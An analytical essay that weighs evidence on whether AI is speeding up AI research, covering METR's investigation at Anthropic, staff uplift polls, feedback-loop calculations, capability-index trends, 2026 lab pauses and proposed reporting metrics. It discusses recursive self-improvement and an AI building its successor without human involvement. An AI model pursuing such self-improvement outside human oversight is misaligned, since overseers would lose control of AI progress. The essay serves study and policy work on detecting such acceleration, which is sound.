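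A randomised trial would be better evidence. METR ran one with 16 experienced software developers in early 2025. AI made them less productive, and they overestimated its effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but trials have become harder to run. In a February update on its later trial, METR (2026) described selection problems. If developers refuse to do certain tasks without AI, a trial loses the tasks on which AI helps most, and its estimate of AI's benefit will be too low. METR suggested shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.

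Anthropic's best-known figure is a fourfold uplift, which came from a Slack poll of 130 people. It appeared in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document describing the model's abilities and risks. By October, users of Anthropic's best internal model put their uplift at about twelvefold, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

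METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and an individual's gain isn't the same as the company's. The upward trend might still be informative if people exaggerate by the same factor each time. But employees who know that a model is better may pick a higher number for that reason alone.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic also measures how much of the research AI carries out, using an R&D Automation Index that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. It at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent, and worked fully autonomously in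 none of the areas measured.

Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records. There is no standard method for compiling such an index, and the company concedes that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The index could also rise because cheap AI labour takes on tasks nobody would have bothered with before.

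If the tasks Claude leads took no human time, and everything else took as long as before, people would have 26 per cent less to do. They could then work at most 1.35 times as fast, even though the share of tasks Claude leads rose 26-fold. Time spent supervising Claude would make the gain smaller, while Claude's help with the remaining tasks would make it larger, possibly much larger.

The share of research compute that OpenAI uses for internal coding rose 100-fold in six months, but this is just as hard to convert into a speed-up. The share must have started below 1 per cent, and it could now be 5 per cent or 50, depending on whether it started at 0.05 or 0.5 per cent. The rise does show that OpenAI thinks AI labour merits a far larger share of its scarce chips than it did six months earlier.

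There is also some evidence that AI is improving at judgement, one of the tasks that could remain a human bottleneck. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions about AI research, Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. But choosing well at a given point in a project is easier than deciding what the project should be.

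### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave METR data on training, compute and unreleased models and let it interview staff. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thought the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The main measurement, from Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, was 1.9.

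METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI had caused about 80 per cent of it. If so, AI accounts for 0.72 of the rise in pace from 1 to 1.9, and without it the pace would have reached only about 1.18. That means AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6. Applying the same 80 per cent to METR's full range gives a factor between 1.2 and 2.1. These factors exclude any help AI was already giving before October 2025, which is part of the baseline.

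A twelvefold gain for individuals could be compatible with the company's modest acceleration. If labour makes up a third of research input and lambda is 0.5, a twelvefold increase in labour speeds up progress only about 1.5-fold at first. The close match with the company's acceleration is partly luck, since both values are assumptions. But the calculation shows that modest acceleration doesn't by itself prove that the staff are mistaken about their own gains.

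Outsiders can't check how METR arrived at 80 per cent. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that details of what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

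Anthropic's estimates had been rising even before METR published. Its recent system cards, cited by the commentator thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reported an acceleration of at least 1.5-fold for Claude Opus 5.5 in September, then about 1.7-fold for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. Many specialists hadn't expected such a large speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted only 1.15- to 1.3-fold for the year.

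METR lists several reasons why 1.9 could be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on other tasks, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR found no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation and isn't confident of this.

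### Does each new model pay for itself?

Progress can double in speed without becoming self-sustaining. In September 2026, before METR's findings came out, Cunningham and colleagues used their condition with three elasticities to roughly calculate whether the feedback was strong enough to make progress self-sustaining.

They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Across models, a score rises by about 6.5 points for each log unit of training compute, that is, each time compute grows 2.72-fold. If better algorithms help as much as extra compute does, one more point takes 1/6.5, or about 0.15 log units, of additional efficiency. With r at 1, research becomes harder by the same proportion. A model that scores one point more than the last must therefore raise research effort by about 15 per cent to keep up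 the pace:

$$\varepsilon_{R,C} > \frac{1}{r\times 6.5}\approx 0.15 \quad\text{if } r=1$$

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

Nobody has measured that step, so Cunningham and colleagues used an average. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies didn't clearly show any uplift for engineers. If uplift has since risen from nothing to fourfold, the gain per point is

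$$\frac{\ln 4}{16}\approx 0.087$$

The gain per point is about 9 per cent, compared with the 15 per cent needed. Multiplying 0.087 by 6.5 gives a loop strength, rψ, of 0.56. The figures don't quite match, because the fourfold uplift was for Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview were three points higher, the gain would be 7.3 per cent per point.

The next table shows how the loop's strength depends on r and on the uplift. Acceleration sustains itself if the strength is above 1.

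| Uplift over 16 ECI points | Gain in research effort per point | Strength if r = 0.5 (31% needed) | Strength if r = 1 (15% needed) | Strength if r = 2 (8% needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2.1% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 2-fold | 4.3% | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 4-fold | 8.7% | 0.28 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| 4-fold, with labour a third of research effort | 2.9% | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

With r at 2, roughly the value that Ho's newer estimate of algorithmic progress implies, the same fourfold uplift makes the loop strong enough. With the 1.4- to 2-fold uplift from METR's survey, the loop is too weak at every r in the table. Even those rows may overstate the loop's strength, because they assume there was no uplift at the start. METR's respondents recalled that uplift was already 1.3-fold in March 2025, a month after Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. A rise from 1.3-fold to 2-fold is only 2.7 per cent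 per point.

The bottom row of the table corrects what is probably the largest error. The fourfold figure is employees' own estimate of how much more they get done. Cunningham and colleagues point out that research output rises by less than that, because labour is only part of research, and they think fourfold is very likely an overestimate anyway.

Averaging over 16 points could also cause an error in the other direction. Suppose uplift grew from nothing to 1.5-fold over the first 12 points, then to 4-fold over the last four. The average would still be 9 per cent per point, but the gain would be 3 per cent per point at first and about 25 per cent at the end, well above the threshold. A pattern like this is quite plausible, because an AI that can finish whole tasks is much more useful to a researcher than one that needs constant correction. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per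 point is rising.

Anthropic's Slack polls would help check the latest step if they were reliable. Reported uplift doubled between Mythos 5 and the best internal model in October. With r at 1, that step passes the threshold if the two models are less than 4.5 ECI points apart, or less than 1.5 points if labour is a third of research effort. Public ECI scores for the internal model would at least settle how far apart the two models are.

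Cunningham and colleagues' other method multiplies gamma by AI's share of research spending, so it doesn't rely on employees' self-reports. They derive a gamma of about 0.15 to 0.3 from older studies, which means that a gain of one ECI point is worth about as much as 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. For each point to add 15 per cent to research effort, AI labour would have to make up about half of all research spending if gamma is 0.3, and practically all of it if gamma is 0.15. If r is 2, a quarter to a half is enough. They think the share is still low, so this method also suggests that the loop is below the threshold, although it combines results from different tasks and generations of models.

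In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. METR's later finding doesn't contradict the calibration. If the numbers of people and chips keep growing as before, a loop with a strength of 0.56 eventually makes progress about 2.3 times as fast as it would be without feedback. A doubled pace at Anthropic could therefore come from a loop with only about half the strength needed to sustain itself.

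### The case for a weak loop

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam puts the loop even further below the threshold. He calculates that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which means a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues gives nearly the same range if r is 1, labour is a third of research effort and uplift is between two- and fourfold. Naam's estimate is therefore well within the range that reasonable assumptions produce, but so are much higher estimates.

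Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* sums up Naam's reasons. OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of research. Each gain in capability produces a smaller speed-up than the last and takes exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign in September that progress was accelerating. METR's report is evidence against that point, at least for Anthropic. Part of the disagreement comes from the unreleased models, whose scores Naam couldn't have seen.

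Naam's newer argument, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmarks with ordinary work. He says that between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly than influential forecasts implied. A computer can mark benchmark tasks as right or wrong, but real research is messier. The same objection applies to METR's 1.9, since the index behind it also measures well-defined tasks. Evidence from OpenAI can't show what happened at Anthropic, though, and Naam notes that Anthropic hasn't released comparable data.

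Many copies of today's models may not help much either. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that agents working in parallel solve many problems faster but help little with harder ones, where the gains from adding agents shrink quickly and may stop. This fits the apple-picking model, in which further copies mostly find the same improvements. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, but the number of agents alone is a poor measure of how much research gets done.

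The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has sped up, but that each unit of progress has taken more resources. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an intelligence explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because research effort could grow even faster.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, accepts that models have become central to building their successors but expects friction to make progress look more linear than exponential in hindsight. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that agents are good at improving one measure, such as a model's error on a test, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. When a laboratory refines a finished model, over 90 per cent of the difficulty comes from gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially if the model mustn't get worse at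 anything else.

Lambert also doubts that people can direct so much AI labour. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some can make use of 30 or 40, but few could think up 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. He expects models to have the same problem when they direct other models. However good the agents are, people will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of chips, which he considers a small but permanent source of friction.

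### What the laboratories' leaders expect

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees with much of Lambert's description but draws a different conclusion. In *Automating AI Research*, he estimates at least a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement. He writes that AI can't yet invent radically new ideas but may not need to, because most progress comes from enlarging a system that works, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

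Clark's evidence includes a test in which Anthropic's models speed up the code that trains a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made the code 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A human researcher needs four to eight hours for a fourfold speed-up. On a broader test, in which agents refine small models for various uses, the best agents scored 25 to 28 per cent and human teams scored 51 per cent. Lambert would call the speed test the kind of narrow problem that agents are good at, and the gap on the broader test supports his view. But Clark expects that gap to close, as similar gaps have on many earlier tests.

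The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition to original results within a few years. He argues that in both fields a persistent worker can find many fairly easy improvements that others have missed. The comparison is weakest for improvements that take a large experiment to check.

OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes the prospect seriously enough that he called for government regulation and a broader slowdown in September, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Both companies have better information than outsiders, but they also have reasons to impress investors, and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. Calls for regulation are less obviously good for business, so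 it is harder to dismiss everything the companies say as marketing.

Most of these statements are about when AI will be able to do the research. Even if Clark is right that AI will build its own successor by 2028, Naam could also be right that diminishing returns will keep that successor from setting off an explosion.

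## Can the record of AI progress show which kind of acceleration it is?

A model gains about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for each log unit of effective compute. A laboratory's pace in points per year is therefore about 6.5 times the sum of the growth rates of its training compute and its algorithmic efficiency. The transition equation gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, so each account of acceleration implies its own curve for ECI progress.

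### Two curves that start alike

Suppose two labs each gain 5.2 points a year until year 0. One, the spending lab, then raises the growth of its training compute and research input from 0.4 to 1.1 a year. The other, the automated lab, keeps its staff and chips constant and hands its research over to AI, which raises efficiency growth to 1.5 a year. Lambda and beta are 0.5 at both labs. The automated lab's feedback loop has a strength (rψ) of 1.075, slightly above the threshold.

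| Year | Spending lab, surge continues | Spending lab, surge ends in year 5 | Automated lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 10.3 |
| 2 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| 5 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| 7 | 14.0 | 5.0 | 16.1 |
| 10 | 14.2 | 3.8 | 22.3 |

*Pace of progress in ECI points a year*

The surge speeds up progress at once, because more training compute improves models directly. The pace then climbs more slowly and levels off near 14 points. If the surge ends, the pace immediately drops by more than 40 per cent and keeps falling. At the automated lab, the pace keeps rising even though nobody adds chips or researchers.

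For five years, though, the two paces never differ by more than 0.8 points. Both laboratories gain nearly 60 points in that time, and their scores finish only 2.5 points apart. That gap is smaller than the uncertainty in a single recent model's score: Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 extends about 3 points either way.

The pace rises at both laboratories, but the yearly increase shrinks at one and grows at the other. To tell them apart, an observer has to measure whether the yearly increase is growing or shrinking, which takes much better data than measuring the pace.

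A strong loop would be easier to spot. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) works out a case with full automation, a lambda of 1.40 and a beta of 1.01. The first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. Progress is nearly three times as fast as at the start after four doublings, or about a year, and ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

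Delays make a weak loop even harder to detect. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the delay before an improvement in AI leads to better research. An extra gain in capability grows from one generation of AI to the next if his threshold number, which corresponds to rψ, is above 1. However fast the research is, the gain's growth rate can't exceed the logarithm of that number divided by the delay. With a delay of half a year, the gain takes at least six months to double if the number is 2, and at least 4.8 years if it is 1.075.

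Burtsev concludes that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. In one of his scenarios, the number rises slightly above 1 and falls back before AI reaches general human-level ability. There is no obvious take-off, yet AI reaches that level in 13 years instead of 24. He stresses that the parameters are illustrative, but they show that a loop could cross the threshold and fade without a recognisable change in the curve.

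### A step in 2024 and a straight line since

The clearest change in the public record came in April 2024, when growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90 per cent, from about 8 points a year to about 15, according to Epoch AI.

The pace has hardly changed since. The record rose by 14.8 points a year between OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025. It then rose by 15.8 points a year up to GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the record-setting models since o1-mini, and it rises by 14 points a year.

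At 6.5 points per log unit, a gain of 15 points a year implies that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, and a range of 14 to 16 points implies 9- to 12-fold growth. These figures are rough. The same conversion turns the earlier pace of 8 points a year into 3.4-fold growth, which is less than the 4- to 5-fold growth in training compute alone and would imply that algorithms were getting worse. More likely, training compute grew more slowly for the record-setting models of those years than for the average notable model, or the early scores are inaccurate. Epoch AI itself advises caution with scores from before 2023.

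A step followed by a straight line fits the input-driven account reasonably well, since spending on compute surged after ChatGPT's release and has kept growing fast. AI feedback probably did not cause the step, because AI still had no clear effect on engineers' productivity almost a year later.

The straight line is also evidence against a strong loop, at least for released models. If the loop in Chan and Winter's example had been running since 2024, the pace would have multiplied. But a weak loop could easily go undetected. If Astra's score is as uncertain as Claude Fable 5's, the pace since GPT-5 was between 13 and 19 points a year, and the pace before it is about as uncertain. That uncertainty could conceal a rise as small as the automated lab's, which is only 13 per cent in the first two years. The pace could also have stayed constant because discoveries got harder while AI began to help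 more, and the two effects cancelled out.

The best score overall also doesn't show what happens at each company. Anthropic's best models gained 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, they gained 22.4 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. The factor is 1.4 if the end point is instead Claude Opus 5, which was released in July with a slightly lower score. METR found a factor of 1.9 for nearly the same baseline, using Anthropic's own index and unreleased models. The public scores therefore support METR's finding that Anthropic sped up, but they don't show why. Part of the gain may be catching up, because Sonnet 4.5 was 3 points behind GPT-5.

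Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, but estimates of the acceleration differ. Epoch AI finds an acceleration of 40 per cent in October 2024. Chan and colleagues report that the doubling time fell from about seven months to about three, which would be an acceleration of more than 130 per cent. The comparisons probably cover different periods. More recent horizons can't settle the size of the acceleration, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, so this measure can't reliably show any acceleration since then.

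### New training methods as a third explanation

The step in 2024 may have come from new methods rather than from larger inputs or AI feedback. Epoch AI notes that it roughly coincides with the rise of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with a shift towards reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. The record has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning.

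The dates fit only loosely, because OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview in September 2024, five months after the break. The comparison between 14 and 6 points is also less clear than it seems, because the slower series, which runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, covers a slow period and a faster one. The best score without reasoning rose by only about 2 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024, and then by 11 points a year between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Progress in models without reasoning therefore seems to have sped up too, though several of these scores are uncertain by 4 points or more. Some of the 90 per cent acceleration may reflect how slow progress was in the year after GPT-4.

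A single new method should also raise capability once and then leave the pace of progress as it was. Something like that happened in September 2024, when o1-mini scored about 4 points more than the best model without reasoning. But the pace then stayed high for two years. Laboratories may have kept scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base, which would be a surge in one input that doesn't show up in figures for total training compute. Or the new method may have opened up a line of research with many easy gains, in which case returns were high for a while and will fall as researchers use those gains up. Either way, the pace should eventually slow even if total spending does not change.

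### How the scale can create an acceleration

Whether progress is accelerating depends partly on the units. The next table shows the same imaginary models on four scales. It assumes 15 ECI points of progress a year and uses Whitfill and colleagues' estimate that the time horizon grows by 0.45 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in effective compute. The benchmark is invented.

| Year | ECI | Effective compute, relative to the start | Time horizon in hours | Benchmark tasks solved |
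|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 1 | 1 | 12% |
| 1 | 145 | 10 | 2.8 | 50% |
| 2 | 160 | 100 | 8 | 88% |
| 3 | 175 | 1,000 | 23 | 98% |

Progress is steady in ECI points, speeds up in hours and slows down on the benchmark, which has almost no tasks left to solve. If *s* is a model's score on one scale and *S = f(s)* its score on another, then

$$\ddot S = f'(s)\,\ddot s + f''(s)\,\dot s^{2}$$

When progress on the first scale is steady, the first term is zero. Any acceleration on the second scale then comes only from the curvature of *f*, the rule that converts the first score into the second.

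To avoid this problem, Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons before looking for an acceleration, which makes their growth roughly a straight line. This convention is sensible, but it assumes that going from one hour to two is as much progress as going from 100 hours to 200. Even the logarithm could curve upwards while the underlying progress stayed steady. An AI that could finish tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, so the horizon has to grow faster and faster as AI approaches that point.

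The ECI has a similar weakness. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but these anchors set only the scale's zero point and the size of its unit. The spacing of all other models depends on the statistical method that combines the benchmarks. The ECI rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, which makes the spacing more credible but doesn't prove that a point gained in 2026 matters as much for research as a point gained in 2023.

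Whether the record shows acceleration depends partly on the type of line fitted to it. Epoch AI has also published a single average for the whole record, about 12 points a year, which is as large as the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. A single straight line has a constant slope, so it can't show acceleration, while two lines with a break between them can show only a sudden change. If progress had sped up gradually from 2022 to 2026, a search for the best break would still find one somewhere in the middle.

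Cost would be a better scale. Burtsev proposes measuring capability by how far the cost of a fixed set of tasks falls when quality and prices are held constant. A halving of cost then means the same thing in every year. But the measure misses new abilities, because a task that no earlier model could do has no starting cost.

### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

The most direct test is to see what happens when the growth of chips or staff slows. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, it directly contributes about 10 points of the present pace of 15. If that growth stopped, the pace would fall to about 5 points under either account, so the initial drop wouldn't settle the question. Over the next few years, the pace would fall further if progress is input-driven and rise if the loop sustains itself. The test is slightly biased against the loop, because some algorithms help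 only at larger scale.

Another test works even before a slowdown. It compares progress with the people and chips used to produce it, without counting AI labour. If efficiency had risen tenfold at both imaginary laboratories and each had the same staff and chips as in year 0, the spending lab would raise efficiency further at 32 per cent of the original pace, because discoveries have got harder, while the automated lab would do so at 109 per cent. This gap is far larger than any difference between their curves in the first five years. A major new method could also raise progress per researcher, so one good year wouldn't be enough to show that automation was responsible.

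Researchers could also compare uplift across successive models. Errors in the scores are too large for a comparison of neighbouring models to show whether each ECI point adds about 9 per cent to research effort, the rough average, or the 15 per cent needed if r is 1. Over five points, research effort would rise 1.5-fold at the lower rate and 2.2-fold at the higher one, and a careful experiment could detect that difference. Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial to measure how much productivity rises with capability. A laboratory could, for example, give some teams the newest model and others the previous one.

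Gaps between laboratories are another clue. When two laboratories' inputs grow equally fast, they should keep pace with each other if progress is input-driven, but if each has its own strong feedback loop, the leader's better AI should widen its lead.

In January 2025, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 3 points behind the best score. The best Chinese model was 8 points behind in May 2026 and 5 points behind in July, when Kimi K3 came out. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored nearly 10 points more than Kimi K3. The gap may be widening, but release dates alone can move it by several points. It is hard to conclude more without knowing how fast each side's chips and staff grew.

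Ideas also spread between laboratories. Burtsev shows that laboratories, like the linked technologies in the model by Davidson and colleagues, can sustain an acceleration together even if none could do so alone. Suppose a gain at either of two laboratories brings a further gain of 0.7 times its size at that laboratory and 0.4 times its size at the other. Each laboratory's own loop would fade in isolation, but together they have a strength of 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, and the gap between the laboratories needn't widen. A stable gap is therefore evidence against strong loops within individual laboratories, but not against a loop they share.

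### Did the pauses of 2026 provide a test?

Several laboratories paused part of their work in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. In September, OpenAI said it would pause further training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

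These pauses are too short to show up in public scores. At 15 points a year, scores rise about 0.6 points in two weeks, and even a complete halt of ten weeks would mean only 3 points less progress, about the margin of error for one model. The pauses are also a poor test because a pause in training delays the next model but leaves the company with its chips and researchers, who can prepare experiments in the meantime.

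OpenAI's September pause comes closest to a useful test, because it removed the most capable AI agents from the research while the staff stayed. If the researchers' output fell sharply, that would be some evidence of how much the agents had been contributing. Only OpenAI could check this, and the simultaneous pause in training would make the result hard to interpret. A cleaner test would withdraw only the newest model from randomly chosen teams for a month or two.

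Some proposals for slowing AI down would make better tests. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) mentions caps on the compute used for capabilities research and a mandatory lag before a laboratory uses a new model in its own research. A cap would hold an important input fixed, as the definition of self-sustaining acceleration requires. A lag would lengthen the delay in Burtsev's model, which would slow a loop above the threshold without pushing it below, so anyone could tell how much the loop had been adding to progress only after progress responded to the lag.

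### What laboratories could publish

AI companies hold most of the missing data. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, several of which are relevant to the cause of acceleration. One is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score, ideally for both training and running a model. Others are the number of researchers, how they spend their time, and how a company divides its compute among research activities.

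Another metric, compute's share of research spending, is ambiguous. It would rise if AI replaced researchers, but also if a company bought more chips for larger training runs. A shift of compute towards running AI for internal work is a more specific sign. Because such figures are commercially sensitive, the paper suggests that companies report some of them to governments confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals.

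Chan and Winter's paper, whose co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, goes further and proposes that policymakers consider making such reports mandatory. The reports would cover how spending is divided among people, experiments and AI labour, which researchers need to know to estimate r. To detect the start of an explosion, the paper suggests tracking AI's share of research contributions and the pace of efficiency gains.

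Cunningham and colleagues ask for more detailed figures:

- the training compute of models released since 2024
- efficiency gains at several scales of training
- total research spending each year, with a price index suited to AI research
- staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers listed separately
- the share of technical advances that AI produced

The first two would show how much of the recent progress came from algorithms, and whether those gains depend on scale. The next two would show how fast the company's staff and supply of chips had grown in real terms. With a few years of such data for one company, outsiders could compare its progress with its inputs and see whether AI's contribution had begun to outweigh the growing difficulty of research.

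Burtsev would add the share of AI-made improvements that reach the next model. The maintainer of the NanoGPT contest, for instance, would have accepted only part of the best agent's speedup. If a laboratory rejects many of its agents' ideas, or takes a year to build them into a model, the loop is weaker or slower than the agents' test scores suggest.

*Comprehension Audits* objects that metrics like those of Chan and Padarath's team lag behind the automation they track, and that nobody knows which value should count as dangerous. The first objection is serious, since a strong feedback loop could multiply the pace of progress within a year, before companies had published two annual reports. The second applies less to the strength of the feedback loop, which has a natural threshold at 1. But current estimates range from about 0.1 to above 1, so they would have to become much more precise before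 a government could act on a reading of 0.9.
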